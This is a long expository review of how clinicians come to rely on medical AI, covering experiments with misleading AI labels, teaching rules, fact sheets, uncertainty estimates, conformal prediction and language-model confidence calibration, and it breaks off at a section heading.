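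The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The second experiment involved 118 other physicians and a drug that had no effect.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
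| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled less sensitive | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right. A physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To find the error, the physician had to compare the two groups using only treated patients or only untreated ones.

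The ratings were almost the same in both experiments, although the drug's true effect fell from 50 points to zero. Physicians may have paid attention mainly to the patients they treated, 70% of whom recovered in both experiments. The recovery rate differed only among untreated patients, and in the second experiment the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" group untreated. Sixty patients are too few to show that a drug's effect is exactly zero, but a physician who used all the outcomes could have ruled out a benefit of more than about 25 points.

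One objection is that the physicians had no history, examination or test results to work from, and knew nothing about the disease or the drug. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been a sensible response to this uncertainty, and they did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI. The lack of information justifies the treatment decisions better than it justifies the ratings, which physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. Real patients would offer more clues that a label was wrong, but feedback on a ward is slower and less complete, so it is hard to say whether the experiment exaggerates the problem.

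The physicians' opinions of AI didn't predict who would be misled. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the meaningless labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither a physician's rating nor their general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how strongly the labels influenced treatment.

### Feedback without details of the failures

A hospital could try to make up for missing feedback by telling clinicians how well they and the AI have done. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists looking for cancer on prostate MRI scans. The radiologists first read 75 scans, giving their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. At least 30 days later, they received a summary of their accuracy without the AI, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. They then read 100 scans, including 50 from the first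 round.

On those 50 scans, the radiologists had been right 62.5% of the time alone and 65.7% with the AI. After the feedback they were right 64.7% of the time, which was not a significant change. The AI alone was right on 70%.

The feedback did not describe the scans on which the AI tended to fail, so it could only teach radiologists to follow the AI more or less often overall. That could still have helped, because in the first round they had changed their diagnosis in only about 20% of disagreements, and when they kept it they were right less than half the time. But they had little evidence for working out the AI's weak spots themselves. In an example of the feedback page, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 8 of 75 scans.

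Chen and colleagues also changed the order of work in the second round, so that radiologists saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the new order, and one could have hidden the other.

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested a simpler approach in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a quasi-experimental study at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty physicians diagnosed 20 written cases, with three minutes for each. Every case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half the lists contained the right one. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. The "trust calibration" consisted only of this question, which gave them no information about the AI.

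The physicians who answered the question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the control group. The difference was not significant, and with so few participants, the question could have lowered accuracy by up to 13 percentage points or raised it by up to 4. Physicians recognised that the list contained the right diagnosis in 87 of 100 judgements when it did, but recognised that the diagnosis was missing in only 36 of 100 when it was.

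Physicians who judged the list correctly also made the right diagnosis more often than those who misjudged it (54.5% compared with 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues see this as a sign that more accurate calibration could improve diagnosis. However, a physician who already knows the diagnosis can look for it on the list, so diagnosing correctly may have helped physicians judge the list, rather than the reverse.

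### Teaching with examples and rules

More specific teaching shows people where the AI is weak. In a 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues used nine examples selected by an algorithm to teach this to 50 people recruited online, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After each example, learners saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting questions, and then wrote their own rule for when to use the AI.

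In the test that followed, the taught group could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer. They scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had not been taught. The comparison favored the untaught group, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 learners wrote rules that correctly described the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Those learners scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. People who are good at the task may also be good at drawing lessons from examples, so the correct rules may not explain the whole difference. Half the learners missed a pattern that had no exceptions, which is a reason to tell learners the rule outright.

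*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to teach people when to rely on an AI. An algorithm searches past cases for groups in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. A language model then describes each group in plain words, for example as night-time images of a highway with little traffic. Learners try a case from each group and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule for relying on the AI in that group, along with human and AI accuracy on its cases.

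The researchers tested the method on two tasks, again with people recruited online. In one, participants decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
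| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, rules shown only during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, people who learned the rules reached 82.6%, better than either the AI or people working alone. They beat the untaught group by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but read no rules, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the whole gain from the rules. That may be true, but the 2.2-point difference between the rules group and the practice group is small enough to be due to chance.

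The rules made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people alone, so there were probably few kinds of question on which people would have done better to ignore it. Its responses also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which warned people without any teaching.

These experiments show that rules can work, at least for laypeople on a simple visual task. Clinicians would understand a medical rule more deeply, but they might also hold beliefs about the AI that the rule would have to overcome.

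### Fact sheets

A fact sheet is the easiest way to tell clinicians about a model. It lists the model's inputs, the source of its training data and its accuracy, ideally for different groups of patients. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers pass on what they learn in testing as short descriptions of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases.

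Mozannar and colleagues gave a sheet of this kind to everyone in their 2023 experiments, so they could not measure its effect. On the traffic-light task, people who had the sheet but no further teaching were no more accurate with the AI than without it, though they might have done worse with the AI if they had not had the sheet.

To use the sheet, people also had to know more than the task asked of them. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none, so people had to know how many traffic lights were in the blurred image. A clinical fact sheet could easily have the same problem. If a sepsis fact sheet gave accuracy by source of infection, the doctor often wouldn't know which figure applied, because the source is often unknown when the alert appears.

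Age and ward are more useful because a clinician always knows them. For example, a table of sensitivities would be harder to act on than a one-line note that, for patients under 34, an alert from Epic's model is more informative than no alert.

Personal experience with a model may soon outweigh the information on the sheet. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments with laypeople. According to Mozannar and colleagues' summary, a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but the effect shrank quickly once they had seen the model in use. A nurse's first 30 alerts could therefore affect her trust more than an accuracy figure based on thousands of patients.

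### Which weaknesses people can learn

Whether people can learn a model's weaknesses also depends on the weaknesses themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between cases an AI gets right and cases it gets wrong the "error boundary". They argue that people learn this boundary more easily if a few features describe it and if the errors are consistent, meaning that the AI always fails on one side of the line and always succeeds on the other.

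They tested this with a game in which players recruited online checked objects on an assembly line. Accepting the AI's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while declining it had no effect on earnings. Accepting therefore made money on average only when the AI was more than 80% likely to be right. Players learned the result after every round.

One player's AI failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles but kept losing money on blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Players generally scored higher when the AI failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations. Their scores also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features.

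A nurse would need 145 alerts of each kind because the model's errors are inconsistent. If alerts were always false in surgical patients and always true in medical ones, she would notice after a handful. With PPVs of 13% and 26%, most alerts are false in both groups, so she learns very little from a single case. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can also look random to a person who sees different information from the model. For example, the model may fail because of an unusual laboratory trend that the nurse hasn't looked at.

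Many weaknesses of sepsis models are easy to describe and remember but don't consistently cause errors. For example, a model that is worse in intensive care is still right about many patients there. The unstable scores that version 2 of Epic's model gives before the first blood count are better to teach, because a clinician can recognise the situation at once and the advice to disregard the score applies to every patient in it.

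Clinicians who know about a weakness can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a video-game experiment in which researchers planted faults in an AI that controlled soldiers. One fault appeared only when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the fault could lure enemies out of that area and keep using the AI. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a sepsis score is unreliable without a blood count could order the test sooner.

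The same paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one. Suppose one model is right in 90% of cases and its errors are scattered. Another is right in 88% of cases and wrong only for the 12% of patients who have just had surgery. A clinician who follows the second model for everyone else, and is right about 80% of the surgical patients, would be right in 97.6% of all cases. No real model's errors are confined so exactly to one group, but a hospital choosing between two models of similar accuracy has good reason to prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. An update can also change which cases a model gets wrong, which is why *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that new versions should fit what users have come to expect.

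### The problem with language models

A large language model's weaknesses are much harder to summarise in a few rules than a sepsis model's, because a sepsis model calculates one score from a fixed set of inputs, while a language model can respond to almost any question. Doctors also cannot reliably predict its failures from how hard a question seems to them, since it can succeed on a difficult question and fail on an easy one. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier.

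*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such failures. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

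People bid less as the AI made more errors, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids based only on the success rate they had seen would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may also have doubted their own ability. Errors on easy diagrams didn't clearly make people more cautious than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, and the difference was not significant. The average bids don't show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid.

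Physicians may find it hard to judge a language model's reasoning even with the answer in front of them. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated analyses of nine clinical cases by six language models and by other physicians. They scored each analysis on qualities such as diagnostic accuracy and soundness of reasoning, and ranked the analyses of each case. The leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, consistently ranked near the top, while physicians working outside their specialty usually ranked near the bottom.

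The models' perceived capability rose with their scores on standard medical tests, but more slowly at higher scores. A physician might therefore hardly notice the difference between a good model and a better one. Raters agreed least on three cases involving rare conditions. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was below 0.3 for these cases, compared with 0.46 for one of the others.

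The raters could see reference answers, so the study does not test whether they could have spotted errors without them. They would probably agree even less on a ward, where they wouldn't have those answers. If physicians can't agree on how good an analysis of a rare disease is, they are unlikely to learn from ordinary use how much to trust the model on such diseases.

General training may not be enough, since wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial even after a 20-hour course on AI. Teaching the model's weak subjects may not help much either. In the exam experiment, Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included subjects on which GPT-3.5 did much better or worse than average, but learning rules about them brought no gain. A hospital that uses a language model for one narrow task, such as summarising discharge letters, is more likely to find a few failures that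 staff can recognise. For open-ended questions, a warning attached to the individual answer may be more useful than a list of weak topics.

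## Estimating how uncertain a single prediction is

A warning on an individual answer requires a numerical estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about that patient. Researchers call this case-level uncertainty.

### What the number has to do

The AI in the reliance example is right on 97% of 800 common cases and 62% of 200 uncommon ones. Labeling every answer "90% sure" would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help the clinician tell which answers to doubt. Labeling the common cases 97% and the uncommon ones 62% would match the overall accuracy just as well, and the clinician could use those labels to decide when to follow the AI.

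A useful uncertainty score therefore has to be higher for the model's errors than for its correct answers. AUROC can measure this too, as the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. The pair of labels has an AUROC of 0.81, and the single label has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) describes two models that are wrong equally often, but only one has lower confidence when it is wrong. Only that model's confidence helps a clinician choose which cases to re-examine.

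The stated confidence also has to match how often the model is correct. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. The single 90% label has a calibration error of zero, even though it is 28 points too high for the uncommon cases and 7 points too low for the common ones. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the confidence in a single prediction is accurate, unless researchers also check ranking and calibration within patient groups.

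### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar patients

Suppose a sepsis model gives two patients a 50% risk. The training data include thousands of people whose records closely resemble the first patient's, and half of them developed sepsis. The second patient has a rare blood disorder, and the training data include only four people like her. The first prediction is uncertain because similar patients had different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), while the second is uncertain because the model has too little data on patients like her (epistemic uncertainty). Thousands more records of similar patients would make the second estimate more precise but leave the first at 50%.

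*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a 2026 review, adds that people can't make better predictions than the model when a case is truly ambiguous. That holds only for people who see only the model's inputs. A doctor can examine the patient or order a test that the model doesn't use, and the new information may resolve the ambiguity.

An interval around a model's risk estimate can show that the model was developed with data from too few similar patients. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 54-year-old with a brain injury. The CRASH model puts the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. The risk is high anywhere in that range. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the estimate would be little help with a decision.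 Intervals are wider for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, and Riley and colleagues suggest that a very wide interval can justify not using the model for that patient.

An ambiguous case and an unfamiliar patient call for different responses. In the ambiguous case, the 50% is about as good an estimate as the record allows, so the doctor can compare it with the treatment threshold, watch the patient closely or look for new information. For the unfamiliar patient, the doctor should give the 50% little weight and rely on their own assessment or a specialist's. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that most clinical systems merge the two kinds of uncertainty into one confidence score, so clinicians cannot tell which response fits.

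*CURE-AI*, a framework published in 2026, bases rules on this distinction. If the model's own uncertainty is high and some of its inputs are missing, the system prompts for them. If the inputs are complete and the case is still ambiguous, it advises against further testing. The second rule seems too strict, because a test outside the model's inputs could still help. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate cleanly. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* points out that noisy data make individual cases ambiguous and also make a good model harder to fit.

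A wide interval rarely changes the best immediate decision, because that depends mainly on the average of the plausible risks. It can change the decision when the estimated risk is close to the threshold for acting. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more. The model's formula gives 5.1%, but the average over plausible versions of the model is 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. More often, a wide interval is a reason to find out more before acting.

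### Recalibration and disagreement between models

The easiest way to estimate uncertainty for a single case is to take the model's own probability and correct it against past cases. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same constant. With a constant of 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81% and 80% becomes 67%. This can correct general overconfidence. But it keeps the predictions in the same order, so it doesn't make errors any easier to tell from correct answers, as *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) notes. A single constant also can't fix a model that is overconfident in one patient group and underconfident in another.

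Another approach is to train several versions of the model (an ensemble) and measure how much their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. Suppose five versions put a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is 53%, but the spread shows that the estimate depends heavily on which version the hospital uses. If all five estimates were between 52% and 54%, the case would look ambiguous rather than unfamiliar to the model.

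Measuring disagreement between versions of a model takes several runs per patient, and agreement can be falsely reassuring because versions trained on the same records have the same gaps and may all make the same mistake. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* warns that several widely used methods of this general kind do not guarantee that their uncertainty estimates reflect how much evidence the model has about a patient. It favours methods that measure how close the patient is to the training data.

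### Distance from the training data

*PolypSAM-Open* (Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) shows why distance can matter. The study took a model that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images and tested it on 590 images of snares, forceps and other instruments that were not in its training data. An ideal uncertainty score would be higher for every instrument than for any polyp. With standard training, the AUROC was 0.43, so the uncertainty score tended to be lower for instruments than for polyps.

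The team then trained a version of the model that also measures how far an image's internal representation is from a central point. Training pulled the representations of polyp images towards that point and pushed those of random noise away. This distance separated instruments from polyps with an AUROC of 0.95, and the model outlined polyps as accurately as before. Three standard uncertainty scores, calculated from the same model's outlines, reached only 0.51 to 0.68, because instruments have sharp edges and the model outlines them with high confidence.

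At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of polyps, the distance score catches 79% of the instruments. The other 21% would still get an ordinary polyp outline with no warning. The 79% may be somewhat too high, because the polyp and instrument images came from different collections and the score may partly reflect differences between the collections.

A patient's distance from the training data is a poor measure of how ambiguous the case is. The diagnosis can be highly uncertain even when the patient closely resembles thousands in the training data, and it may be obvious when the patient is unusual. A hospital that uses distance to detect unfamiliar patients still needs a calibrated probability for the familiar ones.

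### Conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and uses past cases to decide how large the set must be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method. For example, a hospital might have 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data, and want the set to include the right diagnosis for at least 90% of new patients.

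1. For each past patient, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The resulting score is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the cut-off. With n past cases and an error target of α, it is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
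4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. If the model assigns a patient 85% for sepsis, 10% for another infection and 5% for no infection, the set contains only sepsis. If it assigns 45%, 40% and 15%, the set contains both sepsis and another infection.

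The method works because the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past ones. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The share of sets that contain the right diagnosis is called coverage. The 90% is an average over possible samples of past patients. With one sample of 99, long-run coverage will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and with 1,000 past cases, within about 1 point.

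This argument holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be useless. Good scores give small sets for easy patients and larger ones for hard patients, so set size can act as a measure of uncertainty.

The 90% applies to all the sets taken together, so sets with a single answer can be right less often. Suppose the question is whether a patient has sepsis, and 500 of 1,000 patients get the set "yes or no". Those sets are always right, so all 100 permitted errors can fall among the 500 patients who get a single answer. Those single answers would be right only 80% of the time. A set can also be empty, as *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains. This means that no answer met the cut-off, and a clinician shouldn't take it to mean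 that nothing is wrong.

The sets can also fail on rare conditions. If 3% of patients have sepsis, the sets could leave out sepsis for everyone and still be right 97% of the time. Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome, using past patients who had that outcome, addresses this. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does so for three courses of sepsis (rapid death, persistent illness and recovery), so the error target applies to each.

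### Coverage within patient groups

A method with 90% coverage overall can have 95% coverage for four-fifths of patients and only 70% for the rest (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%). A clinician treating someone in the smaller group would then face a 30% error rate, three times the overall rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

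Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual unless its ranges are infinitely wide. A guarantee for every large group is possible but requires wider ranges. Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of its patients. If it sets overall coverage at 98%, then even if all the errors fell in the smallest such group, the error rate there would be 2% divided by 0.2, or 10%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this, so the hospital would have to give every patient the wide ranges that come with 98% coverage.

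A less demanding method is to name the groups in advance and calculate a cut-off for each from its own past cases, but this can fail badly when a group is small. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested it on forecasts of brain-scan measurements, cognitive scores and other markers in people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Each prediction was a range of values rather than a set of diagnoses. The table shows how often the range contained the true values in two high-risk groups from one cohort. One group had more severe dementia, and the other had two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

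| Group and target | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-off, few past cases | Separate cut-off, more past cases | Width of the last range, relative to a standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More severe dementia, 90% | 83% | 78% | 90% | 2.1 |
| More severe dementia, 95% | 88% | 73% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Two copies of APOE4, 90% | 87% | 56% | 91% | 1.6 |
| Two copies of APOE4, 95% | 96% | 58% | 93% | 1.6 |

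A single cut-off gives too little coverage in a group where the model makes larger errors than usual, and collecting more data from the whole population doesn't help. A separate cut-off for the group fixes this but needs enough past cases from that group. With four past cases, even using the largest of their scores as the cut-off gives only 80% coverage, because the new patient's score has a one in five chance of exceeding all four. A group needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. The team increased the number of cases by using nearly the whole cohort for calibration and scoring each person with a version of the model that had not trained on them.

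As the last column shows, a reliable 90% range for people with more severe dementia was about twice as wide as the standard one. A range that wide may be too vague to guide a decision, but the standard range overstated the precision of the prediction. Each group in the table has only 40 or 45 follow-up visits, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The paper's abstract also overstates how often a single cut-off fails. It reports failure in 57 of 68 checks on high-risk groups (84%), but the detailed results give 44%. The failure rate for separate cut-offs based on few cases was 71%.

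Zhong and colleagues found the shortfall mainly in groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity. Across groups defined by age, sex, race and education, the shortfall averaged zero, but it was about 5 points in people aged 80 and over. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), however, found that a single cut-off covered Black and Asian participants less well, and that wider ranges for those groups restored coverage.

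A hospital may not know which patient groups matter. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records to test methods that look for poorly covered groups or calibrate on similar patients. Several improved coverage but often produced much larger prediction sets. The paper's own method learns which patients tend to have similar errors and lets them share past cases. It narrowed the gaps in coverage with sets that were smaller or about as large.

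None of these corrections helps if new patients differ from the past cases used to set the cut-off. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, prediction sets with a 95% coverage target included the correct class for 94.2% of test cases. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, sets with the same target did so for only about 85% of pancreatic cancer patients from a different cohort, even after a correction for differences between the cohorts. A hospital should therefore calculate the cut-off from its own recent patients.

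### Confidence from language models

When asked how sure it is, a language model often gives an uninformative reply. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that every model tested stated a confidence above 80% on US medical exam questions, whether its answer was right or wrong. The probability a model assigned internally to its chosen answer was more useful because it exceeded 80% more often for correct answers than for wrong ones.

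Somewhat newer models do better on average. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 6 percentage points, and GPT-4o the highest, at about 13. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged across models, calibration error ranged from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions, but a single figure for all of medicine could still hide a specialty in which the models are poorly calibrated.

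A hospital can put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree, instead of asking the model how confident it is. This fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that confidence based on agreement was still too high on problems that called for flexible reasoning. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) found that no method was consistently best. Some methods based on stated confidence did better than those based on agreement or internal probabilities on two sets of consultations, but much worse on exam questions.

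A model's confidence also depends on the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, adding worked examples written by an epilepsy specialist raised the models' average confidence by 21%. A hospital that changes its prompt should therefore recheck its confidence threshold.

Training can improve stated confidence, though less than the headline figures suggest. In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained two fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. They had each model answer every training question ten times, with the real image or a black one and with the original answer options or altered ones. They then trained it to state a confidence close to the share of its answers that were correct. The table gives results for one model, MedGemma, after training on questions from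 the easiest of three test collections.

| Test questions | Accuracy before training | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC for ranking errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (OmniMedVQA) | 71% | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| Medium (PMC-VQA) | 46% | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| Hardest (MedXpertQA) | 24% | 0.66 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On the easiest questions, calibration got slightly worse, but confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones much better. A rival method had a calibration error of only 0.05 on these questions but an AUROC of 0.69, because it gave most answers a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. On the hardest questions, training removed most of the overconfidence, but using the model's confidence to identify its errors was still no better than chance. A clinician would at least learn to distrust its answers in general. The AUROC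 of 0.93 also comes from the collection that supplied the training questions, so 0.64 and 0.51 better indicate how the model would perform on unfamiliar ones.

Tang and Chen trained a model to assign a probability to every option on a list, and compared it with one that wrote its answer as text. The first model's calibration error was lower by up to a factor of ten. The two were similarly accurate on most tasks, although the text model was better at counting cells. The first model also received more detailed training signals, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

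### One probability or five runs

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that also assigns probabilities to listed options. It works through a patient's record, chooses which examination findings, blood tests and scans to look at, and selects a diagnosis. In a test on 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, it was right 86.5% of the time.

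Decision2Care and a rival system, MIRA-v2, were compared on how well a measure of uncertainty identified their errors. For Decision2Care, the measure was the single probability it gave for its diagnosis after one work-up. For MIRA-v2, an agent that runs on a language model, it was agreement across five separate work-ups of the same patient. The single probability separated wrong diagnoses from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Agreement reached between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the language model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. All 546 single work-ups cost $1.31 in total, compared with $103 to $399 for the sets of five.

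With a cut-off of 0.70, Decision2Care kept 269 admissions and passed the other 277 to a clinician. It was right in 265 of the 269 (98.5%), and 67 of its 71 errors were among the cases it passed on. In the 269 admissions with the highest agreement, MIRA-v2 made between 3 and 9 errors.

Part of this success comes from one easy disease. Appendicitis accounts for 130 of the 269 admissions, and the system was right in all 130. In the other 139 it was still right 97.1% of the time. At a hospital with fewer appendicitis cases, the system would probably keep a smaller share of patients. Bao and colleagues tested the probability only as a way of ranking cases, so a clinician shouldn't read 0.70 as a 70% chance of being right.

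The system's confidence usually fell when the evidence was poor. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, the system kept only 4.2% of admissions, but it was wrong in about 16% of those, compared with 1.5% of those it kept using the real records. A cut-off chosen on accurate records can therefore be much less safe when a record is misleading.

### Confident errors

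All four errors that Decision2Care kept involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, and Bao and colleagues traced each to a single imaging report. The system's confidence rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 before the report to between 0.72 and 0.85 after it. In three of the four admissions, the system gave the right diagnosis when the researchers removed the report and repeated the final step.

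In the remaining case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but an ultrasound report described findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder. The system accepted that diagnosis without ordering the blood tests for pancreatitis. When the researchers added the missing lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. One of the other three may not be a real error, because the system diagnosed the bleeding shown on a scan taken the day after gallbladder surgery, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

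In each of these cases, the same report produced both the wrong answer and the high confidence. The other methods can fail in a similar way. Several models can agree because they all rely on the same misleading report, and a patient with an unusual disease can have a record that looks ordinary. A confident error will look just like a confident correct answer, whether a hospital shows the number as a percentage, a colour or a set of diagnoses.

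At the rates in this test, 10,000 admissions would produce about 4,900 confident diagnoses, of which roughly 70 would be wrong. To find those 70, a clinician would need evidence that the system did not use or had misread, such as a blood test it never ordered or the scan itself instead of the written report.

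## Showing uncertainty and explanations to clinicians

Most of Decision2Care's wrong diagnoses came with low confidence, so showing clinicians that confidence would have given them a reason to doubt those diagnoses. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how they interpret the display and whether they have a better answer.

### What the clinician has to infer

A hospital can show uncertainty in several forms, or it can show a reason for the prediction instead.

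| Display | Example | What the clinician has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Sepsis risk 60% | Whether that is high enough to act, and whether the figure holds for patients like this one |
| Category | Low confidence | Where the cut-offs are, and how close this patient is to one |
| Interval | Sepsis risk 35% to 80% | Whether any value in the range would change the decision |
| Set of possible diagnoses | Sepsis or another infection | Which is more likely, and whether the answer could lie outside the set |
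| Warning | Few similar patients in the training data | How far to discount the prediction, without knowing in which direction it might be wrong |
| Reason | High lactate, falling blood pressure | Whether the reason is medically sound, and how likely the prediction is to be right |

Even a percentage is easy to misread, because it can mean either the risk of disease or the chance that the AI is right. A sepsis risk of 10% is a fairly confident prediction that the patient does not have sepsis. A nurse who reads it as 10% confidence would doubt that prediction.

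Explanations are the main alternative to uncertainty displays. They let the clinician judge whether the model's reasons make sense, which could in principle expose an error the model made with high confidence. A doctor who knew that one of Decision2Care's diagnoses rested on a single ultrasound report could have looked at the scan. However, the stated reason may not be the real one. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that different explanation methods can disagree about which inputs mattered, even for the same prediction.

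### Confidence scores

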